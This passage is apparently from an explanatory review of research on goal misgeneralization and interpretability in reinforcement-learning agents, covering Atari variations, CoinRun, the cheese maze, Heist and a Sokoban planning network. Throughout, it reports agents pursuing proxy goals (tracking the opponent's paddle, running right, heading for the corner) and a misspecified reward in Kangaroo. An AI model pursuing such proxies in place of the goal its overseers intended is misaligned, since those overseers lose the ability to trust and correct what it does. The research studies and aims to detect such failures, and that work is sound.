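They tested six kinds of image-based agent on 32 variations of 17 games. Most of the changes were meant to make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. For example, they stopped the cars in *Freeway*, removed the enemies in *Kangaroo* and recoloured the player in *Boxing*. They reasoned that if a change makes a game no harder for people, an agent that does worse after the change must have learned something other than the intended skill.

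To check that the changes were easy for people, Blüml and colleagues recruited 128 participants online (elsewhere they give the number as 134). Each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. Average scores were higher on the variation in 13 games. They fell slightly in *Bank Heist*, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where it changes the maze.

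Every kind of agent did worse on the variations overall. IMPALA, an algorithm that collects experience from many copies of a game at once, held up best among the image-based agents and kept an average score above the expert human level, but it still lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, at 20 percent. Agents that worked from lists or masks of objects coped well with new colours but still failed on most changes to gameplay.

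The table shows average Pong scores, which can range from −21 (worst) to 21 (best). The last column shows the change as Blüml and colleagues measure it, after subtracting the score of random play, which is about −20.6 in both versions.

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
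| MDQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| Human participants | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

Five of the six agents went from winning, in some cases narrowly, to losing heavily. IMPALA barely changed, so training on Pong doesn't always produce the shortcut. Two versions of PPO that received images with the background masked out also kept most of their skill, with their scores falling from 18 and 19 to 12.

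The participants in the human row lost badly in both versions, and their three-point improvement counts as 55 percent only because they started so close to random play. The uncertainty ranges for their two scores overlap widely. In absolute terms, the failing agents did about as well against the lazy opponent as the people did. The first HackAtari paper, by Delfosse and colleagues, gives better evidence that the altered game is playable. PPO scored 18.1 on the lazy-opponent version when trained directly on it, and −12.6 when trained on ordinary Pong.

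The same check weakens the evidence from some other games. PPO trained on the original *Kangaroo* scored zero when the enemies were removed, but so did PPO trained directly on that version for 10 million frames. Without enemies, an agent can only earn points by reaching the young kangaroo or picking up fruit along the way, and an agent that never happens to do either has nothing to learn from. The score of zero therefore doesn't show that the original agent relied on a shortcut. The original game's reward is also misspecified, because an agent earns more points by staying on the bottom floor to punch monkeys than by rescuing the young kangaroo.

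Many of the other drops look like capability failures. When the player's boxer turned red, PPO's score fell from 99 to −1, about what random play achieves. An agent that can no longer tell which boxer it controls would score like that, and the score is no evidence that it was skilfully pursuing another goal. Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts. Their results establish that the agents are brittle, but a drop in score doesn't identify the shortcut. In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues identified the shortcut from a decision tree, then tested it by changing the opponent's behaviour.

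### A wrong goal or a wrong way of finding the ball?

The two 2024 papers describe the Pong failure as a misaligned goal, and the HackAtari paper presents it alongside CoinRun. On that reading, the agent's goal is to keep its paddle level with the opponent's, a proxy that earned nearly the same reward as hitting the ball. The agent may instead have the intended goal of hitting the ball but misperceive where the ball is, because it judges the ball's height from the opponent's paddle.

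Both readings predict the same misses when the opponent stops moving, so we can't use the scores to choose between them. Pong is also less comparable to CoinRun than it seems. A CoinRun agent that misses the coin still dodges obstacles until the end of the level, which shows that it has kept its skills. A Pong agent facing a lazy opponent mostly loses, and we can't tell from its score whether it is carefully matching the other paddle or moving aimlessly.

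A researcher could check this by using memory editing to move the opponent's paddle to a series of chosen heights and recording whether the agent's paddle follows. If it followed reliably, that would rule out a general breakdown. The result still would not distinguish between the two readings, because an agent that mistakes the height of the opponent's paddle for the ball's would also follow the paddle.

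The comparison between agents and devices suggests a third description. "Move up when the other paddle is higher than yours" is a fixed rule, close to what the SCoBot's decision tree computes, and about as short as either of the proposed goals. For an agent this simple, there may be no fact about whether its goal or its perception is at fault. Evidence from inside the network could make the question more meaningful. If the network used the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height, and later layers used that estimate for other purposes, such as angling the return, it would make sense to say the agent was mistaken about the ball.

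Until someone finds such evidence, Pong is a clear example of a shortcut but may not be one of goal misgeneralization. It is also harder to use as a model organism with a wrong goal, because the proxy and the intended target are both moving objects whose positions almost always agree, so ordinary play hardly ever reveals which one the agent is following.

### Object features in CoinRun

In 2020, a team led by Jacob Hilton applied attribution to a layer inside a CoinRun network instead of to the pixels. They trained the agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps, after which it failed about 1 level in 200. They had simplified the usual network to five convolutional layers, which concentrated the object-detecting features in the third layer.

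Let $a$ be the activations of that layer, and let $F$ be the part of the network that turns them into the critic's value estimate. The attribution is

$$a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha .$$

The calculation scales the activations from zero to their actual values and assigns each one its share of the resulting change in the value estimate. The shares add up to exactly $F(a) - F(0)$. In CoinRun the only reward is for getting the coin, so the value estimate is in effect the agent's chance of completing the level, with a small discount for time. An activation with a positive share raises this estimate.

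The team then grouped the layer's channels into a few combinations that accounted for most of the attribution, and labelled each by looking at the image patches that activated it most strongly. They found features for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left, among others. They also found errors by the network. In one frame, it responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as if it were a coin, which raised the estimate from 95 to 98 percent. In another, it responded to the crouching agent as if it were a buzzsaw, which lowered the estimate from 94 to 85 percent. Neither error lasted long enough to affect play.

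To test whether the labels were right, the team edited the network. If $v$ is the direction in activation space that corresponds to buzzsaws, then multiplying the next layer's weights by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{T}}{\lVert v \rVert^{2}}$$

removes that direction from everything the next layer receives, while leaving the rest unchanged. They ran the original and edited agents on 10,000 levels each. The share of levels that the agent failed because of a buzzsaw rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, and failures due to enemies hardly changed. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised the failures they caused from 0.16 to 4.69 percent. Failures due to enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12 to 0.97 percent, possibly because enemies can turn round.

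The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the team made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent failed 32.20 percent of levels because of them, so the edited agent must have had other ways of detecting them. Even so, the edit is much stronger evidence than the maps, because it changed the agent's behavior in the specific way the team predicted. The maps described only the critic's output, which isn't used to choose actions.

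The team published no such edit for the coin feature. It would not have shown much on ordinary levels, because an agent that just runs to the right-hand end would collect the coin there even if it couldn't see it.

### Varied levels and readable features

The readable features all detected objects, whose arrangement varies between CoinRun levels, while the same few images and rules recur in every level. Hilton's team found the earlier layers, which pick up colours and edges, and the later ones, which combine objects, much harder to interpret. This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis, that a network develops readable features for some aspect of its environment when, and generally only when, training varies that aspect enough. They reasoned that a network doesn't need features that would also work elsewhere if it can succeed by memorizing.

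They tested this with seven different numbers of training levels, training two networks for each number. Two researchers then independently judged how often each network's features responded to the same kind of object and affected the value estimate in a sensible way. The table gives averages over the two networks or, for the feature judgments, over all four combinations of researcher and network.

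| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the networks completed more than 99 percent of their own training levels. A network trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorized how many steps were left in each one, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects.

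The trend is strong, but the ratings are rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, the first researcher judged 52.5 percent of the features interpretable and the second 8.75 percent. The researchers did not know how many levels each network had trained on, but they could sometimes guess from how smoothly a network's value estimate rose. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which could have exaggerated it. They called the results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven". The hypothesis also fits poorly with one of their experiments, in which a common technique for generating images that activate a feature produced only clouds of colour, and retraining the agent on randomly generated object images did not help.

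If the hypothesis is right, environments with generated levels are better for inspecting a network than Atari games, whose levels barely vary. But levels can vary in thousands of ways and still keep the one relationship that matters for goal misgeneralization. In all 100,000 CoinRun levels, the coin was next to the wall at the end. Hilton's team mentioned this overlap when they tried to explain why some attributions had the wrong sign. They noted that if coins and long walls always appear together, a critic can divide the credit between them in many ways with the same overall effect.

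### The value of a moved coin

On ordinary levels, the published maps show the coin with positive value, which readers could easily mistake for evidence that the agent's goal is to reach the coin. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, the forum post that accompanied Koch and colleagues' paper, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) ran the published agent on levels with the coin moved. Like their own agents, it ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it.

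jbkjr and Langosco then repeated the attribution analysis on levels with moved coins, and the coin generally no longer received positive value. One feature had clearly detected coins on ordinary levels, but on the altered levels coins appeared in several features together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. None of these features seemed to detect coins independently of their surroundings. They called these results "somewhat inconclusive" and thought a plot of the value estimate over a single episode was clearer. The estimate may have risen slightly at the coin, but it rose far more when the right-hand wall came into view.

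In the original analysis, the network mistook a background shape for a coin. The shape was next to a wall, as every coin in training had been. This is only one frame, but it fits the idea that the network detects coins by their surroundings.

Hilton agreed in a comment on the post that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but raised objections to the reanalysis. The published agent trained on the original version of CoinRun, which shows the agent's speed as two grey squares in the top left corner. The altered levels came from the Procgen version, which doesn't have the squares, so the agent had lost information it normally used in addition to facing a moved coin.

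Hilton's second objection was that jbkjr and Langosco used the altered levels both to find the most important features and to measure their attribution. The original coin feature might still have had some positive attribution there, but too little for the method to select it. Hilton suggested keeping the features from the ordinary levels and using the altered ones only to measure attribution. If the coin feature's attribution did fall, the feature could have been less active or the critic could have given it less weight, and Hilton thought both were likely. Finally, the example images for each feature show only its strongest activations, so a feature that responds weakly to coins may still have coins in most of its examples.

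These objections weaken the claim that the coin loses its value when it moves, but they don't affect the behavioural finding that the agent ignores the coin.

Langosco and colleagues later used a simpler test, comparing the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also made gradient maps, in which the end wall was at least as prominent as the coin, but warned that the maps alone could not rule out the coin being somewhat important.

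The coin had positive attribution in one network and made no difference in another. The difference between the networks could explain this, but both results can also hold for a single network. In an invented example, a critic has one input for the coin and one for the wall, each either 0 or 1, and outputs their sum, capped at 1. When both are present, the attribution formula gives each half the credit, so the coin has an attribution of 0.5. Removing the coin doesn't change the output, because the wall alone still brings it to 1. Nobody has shown that either CoinRun critic works this way, but the example shows why positive attribution doesn't imply that an object is needed.

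Hilton's team reported that the coin raised the critic's estimate on ordinary levels. The moved-coin test does not contradict this, so the maps did not lead the team to a false claim about the agent's goal. A reader who concluded from the maps that the policy pursues the coin would be mistaken, because that assumes that the policy and the critic respond to the same things, and that what holds on ordinary levels also holds when the coin is elsewhere. In Pong, the mistake would be to infer from a highlighted ball that the agent uses the ball to position its paddle. The mistake in the Breakout claim was to treat brightness at one tunnel as evidence about tunnels in general.

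### The actor and the critic learn different proxies

In CoinRun, the policy (also called the actor) and the critic turned out to respond to different things. To test whether the two had learned the same proxy, Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the wall at the end of the level.

In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, whereas a policy pursuing what the critic valued would have made it stop just before the wall or come back. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor's proxy is "move right" and the critic's is "move to the wall", although the reward was for neither.

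This can happen even though the critic's estimates guide the policy's training. The agent could never get past the wall during training, and each episode ended when it touched the coin beside the wall. Until then, every step to the right brought it closer to the wall, so training rewarded a policy that always moves right as much as one that stops at the wall.

The space beyond the wall is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the fall in the critic's estimate there may reflect unfamiliar images as much as a preference for the wall. The policy's behaviour is easier to interpret, because the agent kept moving right where it had never earned a reward for doing so.

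Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true value function, because the policy might have learned something else. To find out what goal the policy has learned, a researcher therefore has to look at the activations the policy uses and test them by changing what the agent does, as Hilton's team did for buzzsaws.

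## Finding and editing a goal inside a maze agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing a trained policy's activations could send it somewhere else in a maze. They used one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese near the upper right corner.

The Procgen maze suits this kind of test because it has a single target, which a researcher can move to any open square without changing anything else. The mazes contain no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares. The mouse starts at the bottom left, and in many mazes its paths to the cheese and to the corner split at one junction, the "decision square", where a single move shows which path the mouse has chosen. The agent sees the whole maze in every frame and, like the standard Procgen agent, has no memory.

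The network's convolutional layers also help because they preserve the layout of the image. Each layer applies the same small filters at every position and outputs a stack of grids called channels. Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023), in the forum post that preceded the paper, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, point out that the network has no dense layers until the end. Halfway through the network, cheese in the top left of the image can affect only activations near the top left of each grid. A researcher can therefore lay a channel over the maze and see which part each activation corresponds to.

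### Predicting the mouse's choice

The network has 3.5 million parameters, more than five times as many as the standard Impala-CNN. During training, the cheese was somewhere in the top right five-by-five region. When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it, sometimes heads for the top right corner, and occasionally does neither.

Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept the roughly 5,000 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression on three distances was right 82.4 percent of the time. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when it was further from the corner, more steps from the decision square, or further from that square in a straight line. Distance from the corner mattered most.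 Removing it lowered accuracy to 75.9 percent, while removing either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

The researchers gave more weight to the straight-line distance to the cheese. An agent that maximizes discounted reward should respond only to the number of steps, so they concluded that seeing the cheese nearby triggers pursuit. The evidence for this is thin, because the coefficient for straight-line distance is negative in their regression on three measures but positive in their regression on six. Across 13 agents trained with different corner sizes, the coefficient is zero for three and positive for one.

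They also concluded that the agent has several goals, which different situations activate. The regression can't establish that, because an agent with one fixed way of trading off two attractions would be just as predictable. A comment under the post makes a better argument against a single proxy. The mouse doesn't earn the reward by reaching the five-by-five region, since it still has to find the cheese there, so "go to the corner" was never a complete account of what worked in training.

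### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 activations in all. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye while moving the cheese and found 11 whose activations tracked its position. In channel 55, for example, the activations are positive where the cheese is and negative elsewhere.

To check whether the policy uses these channels, Mini and colleagues ran a resampling test:

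1. Run the network on maze A with the mouse at the decision square, and note the most likely action.
2. Generate maze B, with different walls but cheese at the same coordinates. Run the network on it and save the activations of the 11 channels.
3. Run maze A again, but overwrite the 11 channels with the saved values and let the later layers finish as usual.
4. See whether the most likely action has changed.
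5. Repeat with activations from a maze where the cheese is somewhere else.

If the channels carry only the cheese's location, activations from maze B, where the cheese is in the same place, should never change the action. In 200 mazes, they changed it in 11 percent of cases, while activations from mazes with the cheese elsewhere changed it in 40 percent. So the policy uses these channels to locate the cheese, but they also carry other information. Even a perfect set of channels would not change the action every time in the second test, because the mouse may ignore the cheese in both places, or both places may lie along the same branch.

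Another measure was less favourable. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The top left figure should be close to zero, yet it is higher than the figure for the random channels. Mini and colleagues call the results somewhat weaker than expected. They suggest they picked channels with large effects of every kind, and that an average can hide a few important changes among many trivial ones. The second explanation is reasonable, since the agent has no real choice at most squares in a maze.

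### Redirecting the mouse

Next, the researchers chose a square in the maze and set the activation at the matching grid position in channel 55 to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze. The mouse often went to the chosen area and ignored the real cheese, although the researchers had changed only one of 32,768 activations and had not retrained the network.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated how likely the edited agent was to walk straight to each possible target. For a target $t$ steps away, the score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves:

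$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t},$$

where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of taking the correct action $a_i$ in position $s_i$. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55, and 0.695 with smaller edits to all 11 channels.

These scores are per-step probabilities, not success rates. If a target is ten steps away and its score is 0.647, the chance of walking there without a wrong move or pause is $0.647^{10}$, or about 1 percent. At 0.695, it is still under 3 percent. The mouse may get there after a few mistakes, but the edit only biases its steps and doesn't guarantee where it ends up.

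The edits worked less well in larger mazes and for targets far from the path between the start and the upper right corner. In the post's comments, one of the researchers gave an off-the-cuff estimate of 50 percent success for the top left and 14 percent for the bottom right. Still, the edits raised the scores of targets at every distance from that path.

Moving the real cheese to the target worked better than any edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits, which they did not find. Part of the gap could also exist because the edits were crude: a few large numbers don't reproduce the pattern that real cheese creates in the same 11 channels. Copying those channels from a maze with real cheese at the target, and scoring the result the same way, would help separate the two explanations.

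Turner and colleagues also edited the whole layer at once. They recorded its activations with and without the cheese while the mouse was at the start, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector throughout the maze made the mouse much less likely to choose the cheese at decision squares in a set of 100 mazes. Adding it had no effect. Using random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent, so the cheese vector's effect was not just the result of disturbing the network. Researchers have since steered language models by adding vectors in a similar way.

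### Looking for the corner

These channels show how the network finds the cheese, which is the intended goal. Researchers have had less success locating the misgeneralized goal, the corner, inside the network.

Mini and colleagues made a "top-right vector" by altering a maze so that the mouse could get further into the top-right corner, then subtracting the original maze's activations from the altered maze's. Adding the vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. Because the edit worked in only one direction, the vector does not isolate whatever normally sends the mouse to the corner.

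*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a follow-up from July 2023, examined the last convolutional layer of the same network. It began with two mazes that differed by one wall, which determined whether the route to the cheese went up or right. Channel 121 was much more active when the route went up. The study then selected mazes where this channel was highly active while the mouse was at the decision square. When the cheese was in its training region, the route to it went up in 99.5 percent of these mazes. When the cheese was elsewhere, the route went up in only 39 percent, yet the mouse still went up in 95 percent. Channel 73 behaved almost the same way for moves to the right. With the cheese outside its training region, the channels that had indicated its direction in training often indicated the direction of the corner instead.

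The researcher then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52 percent of them, up from 40 percent. This shows that the channel pushes the mouse upwards, but it is weak evidence about goals. The mouse starts at the bottom left and seldom needs to go up to reach the bottom right, so any damage to its upward movement should help. Running the same edit with the cheese in the upper left would show whether it can also lower the success rate. Setting 16 channels to zero changed the mouse's behaviour a great deal but clarified nothing, partly because some of those channels are never near zero in normal use.

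The error is visible in the last layer as a push in the wrong direction, but the choice between cheese and corner may arise anywhere before that. The mouse might treat the corner as a stop on the way to the cheese. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) tested this by placing the mouse in the corner with a straightforward path to the cheese on its left. The mouse had about a 51 percent probability of moving down and less than a 10 percent probability of moving left, which counts against the idea, at least in that maze. In another maze, the saliency map was bright near the cheese while the mouse headed away from it. As with the ball in Pong, the map showed that the object affected the output, but not how.

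### A location or a goal?

In a comment on the 2023 post, CatGoddess asked why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation when it could just encode a belief about where the cheese is. If someone moves the pin that marks a customer's house on a courier's map, the courier drives to the wrong street but still intends to deliver the parcel to that customer. *Notes on internal objectives in toy models of agents* makes the more general point that changing a model's information about the world can retarget it while its objective stays fixed. Redirecting the mouse therefore doesn't show that its goal has changed.

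One of the researchers replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for a part of the computation that attracts the agent to a place, which moves with the cheese if there is any. On this view, every motivation consists of mechanical steps, and none of those steps will look like a motivation on its own. That fairly describes the whole circuit, but the edits act on only one of its inputs. CatGoddess also doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a smarter agent with complicated plans, for example to make it put red balls in a blue basket. The researcher agreed, and said the work was mainly of interest for understanding how motivations form.

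Mini and colleagues' own results favour CatGoddess's reading. The edited mouse sometimes ignores the marked location, just as the unedited mouse sometimes ignores real cheese. The channels therefore mark a place where the mouse might go, and the rest of the network determines whether it goes there. The policy uses the channels to choose its moves, so they are more than an object detector, but they don't encode where the mouse is heading.

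A maze with two objects would allow a stricter test. *High-level interpretability* describes one in which the agent has to choose a path using the location of its target object, not the other object. To redirect this agent by editing locations, a researcher would have to work out a new edit for every layout, whereas a single edit to the goal would send the agent to the other object in all of them. The cheese maze can't support this test because cheese is its only object.

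### Agents with more than one target

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, based on a more recent master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, comes closer. Its agent plays Heist, a Procgen game in which it must collect up to three keys, in the order blue, green, red, to reach a gem. Some channels in the network's first layer each detected one kind of object, such as the blue key. In the later convolutional layers, the same channels responded to all four objects at different strengths, and the researcher found none reserved for a particular object.

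The researcher then put the four objects in separate arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks. The agent went to the blue key 93 percent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer sent it to the green key 94 percent of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52 percent of the time.

Changing a single number changes which key the agent collects, which looks more like editing a goal than anything in the cheese maze. However, the keys always came in the same order in training, so the activations may encode the stage of the game. The researcher's explanation is that a positive offset makes the start of the game resemble a later stage, when the agent should be looking for another key. If so, the offset would again change what the agent believes rather than its goal. The researcher also reports randomizing the keys' positions within each arm. If each colour stayed in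 its own arm across trials, pushing the agent in one direction would give the same result.

Another edit clearly affected locations rather than objects. When the researcher set the activations in three arms to zero, the agent went to the fourth. After the objects swapped arms, the agent still avoided the zeroed regions, whatever they contained. The write-up suggests that networks may represent targets differently when they have several goals. But this network also had 5 convolutional layers instead of 15 and trained on an unlimited supply of levels, so the number of goals may not explain the difference.

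Another researcher hoped to find a goal by comparing copies of one agent that pursued different goals. The researcher trained a small network in a 4 by 4 gridworld with three keys and a moving obstacle. Training alternated between two rewards, one for picking up the purple key and one for picking up the blue key, and switched after every 15 rounds of experience. The researcher planned to find the part of the network that differed between the purple-seeking and blue-seeking copies and transplant it from one to the other. Ideally, the researcher would then edit that part so that the agent fetched a key of a colour that had never earned the full reward.

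At first, the agent needed more than 15 rounds to learn either task. Later it usually got back to an average return of 0.9 to 0.95, out of a maximum of about 1, within each phase. This happened with all ten seeds, though some had a few phases where performance collapsed. Larger networks often did no better. The researcher took the quick recovery as a sign that the network had a separate, replaceable goal module.

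Quick recovery suggests that the two tasks shared navigation skills, but it doesn't suggest that the remaining difference between them was stored in one place. The gridworld may also have made switching too easy. Its observations had separate inputs for each colour, so retraining could have changed the agent's target by adjusting a few weights in the first layer. These results come from training alone, before any attempt to find the module or transplant it. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports a successful transplant in the larger game Craftax, using as few as 500 of 5 million weights, even though probes for the goal did no better than a baseline.

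### Why the cheese was easy to find

The cheese is always in view, never moves and looks like nothing else in the maze. A convolutional network applies each filter at every position, so a filter that responds to the cheese's colour produces a grid that is active wherever the cheese is. A convolutional network without memory was therefore almost certain to have something like channel 55.

Editing the goal was less certain to work. Turner and colleagues note that the network could have used the cheese's position to locate the corner. Giving the channels conflicting positions might then have ruined the mouse's navigation, but the mouse still found its way through the maze.

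The corner attracts the mouse even when there is no cheese, but it has no colour or shape of its own, and nobody has found an equally clear channel for it. How easily researchers can find a destination in this network seems to depend more on whether it is a visible object than on how strongly it attracts the agent. This is a serious limitation for studying misgeneralization, because the unintended goal may be a place, a direction or a habit.

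There may also be no explicit goal to find. A commenter on *Trying to isolate objectives* expects this to be the default for small agents, because simple heuristics are enough for them. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that neither behaviour nor internal states can provide an objective measure of goal-directedness. Even if they are right, researchers can still test whether an edit that works in one maze also works in others. The cheese vector usually worked in another maze only when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, as one would expect of an edit to a location.

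Another commenter on the 2023 post suggested using the cheese vector to find where in the network the agent begins to decide its moves. Subtracting the cheese from the pixels would hide it, and subtracting the vector should do the same in any layer that is still decoding the image. The first layer where subtraction no longer has this effect would be where the agent has started planning. Halfway through the network, subtracting the vector was often equivalent to hiding the cheese, but not in every maze. The exceptions could mean that planning has begun by then, or they could arise because the researchers calculated the vector with the mouse at the start and applied it at every other position.

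## Looking for plans and subgoals in Sokoban and Craftax

An agent searches when it compares possible courses of action and chooses one because of where it leads. CoinRun does not require search, and the cheese maze may not either. Search is part of the concern about advanced agents, because an agent that can work out new routes to a wrong goal is harder to anticipate than one with bad habits. But such an agent might also be easier to correct. In 2022, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed "retargeting the search", which means replacing a network's goal while leaving its search skill intact. Researchers could do this if the network's search procedure is separate from the goal.

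Testing ideas like this requires an agent that plans, so researchers need a game that is hard to play well without planning. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, chose the puzzle game Sokoban. Its long-term aim, according to its announcement *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), is to detect mesa-optimizers automatically, understand their goals and modify them.

### The puzzle and the agent

In Sokoban, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled room. It can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the level is lost. The value of a first move can depend on what happens dozens of moves later. The agent earns one point for each box it pushes onto a target and ten for finishing. It loses one point for each box it pushes off a target and a small amount for every step.

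The agent is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Like the maze network, it is convolutional, so positions in its activations correspond to squares on the board. It also has memory, which the maze network lacks. It has three layers with 32 channels each, and before every move it runs through all three layers three times, with each run called a tick. The network has 1.29 million parameters, with no built-in search procedure or model of the game's rules.

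The DRC nevertheless behaves as if it plans. It solves more levels if researchers make it wait before its first move, and the benefit is larger on harder levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that it sometimes walks in a circle before touching any box, although every step reduces its reward. Making it wait six steps at the start of a level removed about 75 percent of the early circles, which suggests that the agent was using them to compute.

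### Reading a plan off the board

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, guessed that a planning agent would represent its plan square by square. They defined two concepts for each square. "Box push direction" is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't do so again in that episode. "Agent approach direction" is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't do so again. Both depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers labelled the squares after each episode ended.

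Bush and colleagues' smallest probe takes the 32 activations at one square in one layer as input and predicts that square's label, using 160 weights. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw observation of that square. Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always predicted it would have high accuracy. They therefore used the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and averaged it over the five labels. A perfect probe scores 1. The table shows these averages for the network's second layer.

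| Concept | Squares the probe reads | From activations | From the raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box push direction | 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction | 9 (3 by 3) | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Agent approach direction | 1 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction | 9 (3 by 3) | 0.89 | 0.46 |

Reading the neighbouring squares improves the baseline a lot but the activation probe very little. The network therefore already stores most of the relevant information about a square at that square's own position.

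The same method also gave evidence against the hypothesis that the agent stores a list of its next ten actions. Probes for "the action in $n$ steps" did only slightly better than their baseline, even though they read a whole layer and had 10,240 weights. The plan seems to resemble a map marked with directions more than a list of moves.

Bush and colleagues then decoded the arrows tick by tick. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. In one level, the network first routed a box down a short corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box. Within a few ticks, it replaced this with a longer route that worked. When the agent was forced to wait, the arrows also became better predictors of its later moves. Bush and colleagues compare the process to a parallel bidirectional search. Their examples make this plausible, but they come from hand-made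 levels chosen for clarity and don't show that the arrows control anything.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. To intervene, they added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route in 90 to 99 percent of the walking levels and 56 to 81 percent of the box levels. With random vectors of similar size, it did so in 28 to 34 percent of the walking levels and 4 to 32 percent of the box levels.

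In another 200 levels, the agent always failed unless it had time to wait, because it pushed the nearest box onto a target where the box blocked a corridor. Some edits to the plan let the agent solve such levels without waiting. Damage to the network could make an agent take a worse route, but is unlikely to make it solve a puzzle it would otherwise fail.

### Predicting a subgoal without controlling it

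Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024, using standard difficult levels instead of hand-made ones. They also trained probes for two subgoals, the next box and the next target. In the table, the average effect is the share of edits that changed the agent's action as intended. For the best case, a success means that at least one of the alternative directions or choices worked.

| Probe | F1 score | Average effect of editing | Best case |
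|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The next-box probe predicted the subgoal fairly well, but editing along its direction rarely changed what the agent did. The network may have no separate variable for the next box, in which case the choice follows from whichever route is ready first. Or it may have one, and the probe found something correlated with it. The researchers also looked for an estimate of how good each plan was and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several complete plans and pick the best.

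### How the network builds a route

A year later, the FAR.AI team inspected all 96 channels of the network by eye instead of using probes to find the plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) classifies 59 of them as path channels. Most of these represent one direction of movement, and a strong activation at a square means that a box, or the agent, will move that way from there. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions at different times.

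The plan is visible in single channels, so the researchers could read much of the planning process from the network's convolutional kernels, which are the weights that connect those channels.

1. Kernels that read the board start short pieces of route at boxes, at targets and at the agent.
2. "Plan-extension kernels" lengthen each piece by one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue.
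3. Walls and targets add negative activation, which stops a route from running through them.
4. If a route reaches a dead end, the same extension kernels carry the negative activation back along it. This erases the last few squares and lets another branch grow.
5. Where two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.
6. The network copies the box's route into the agent's channels, shifted to where the agent must stand to push. Further channels pick out the next move.

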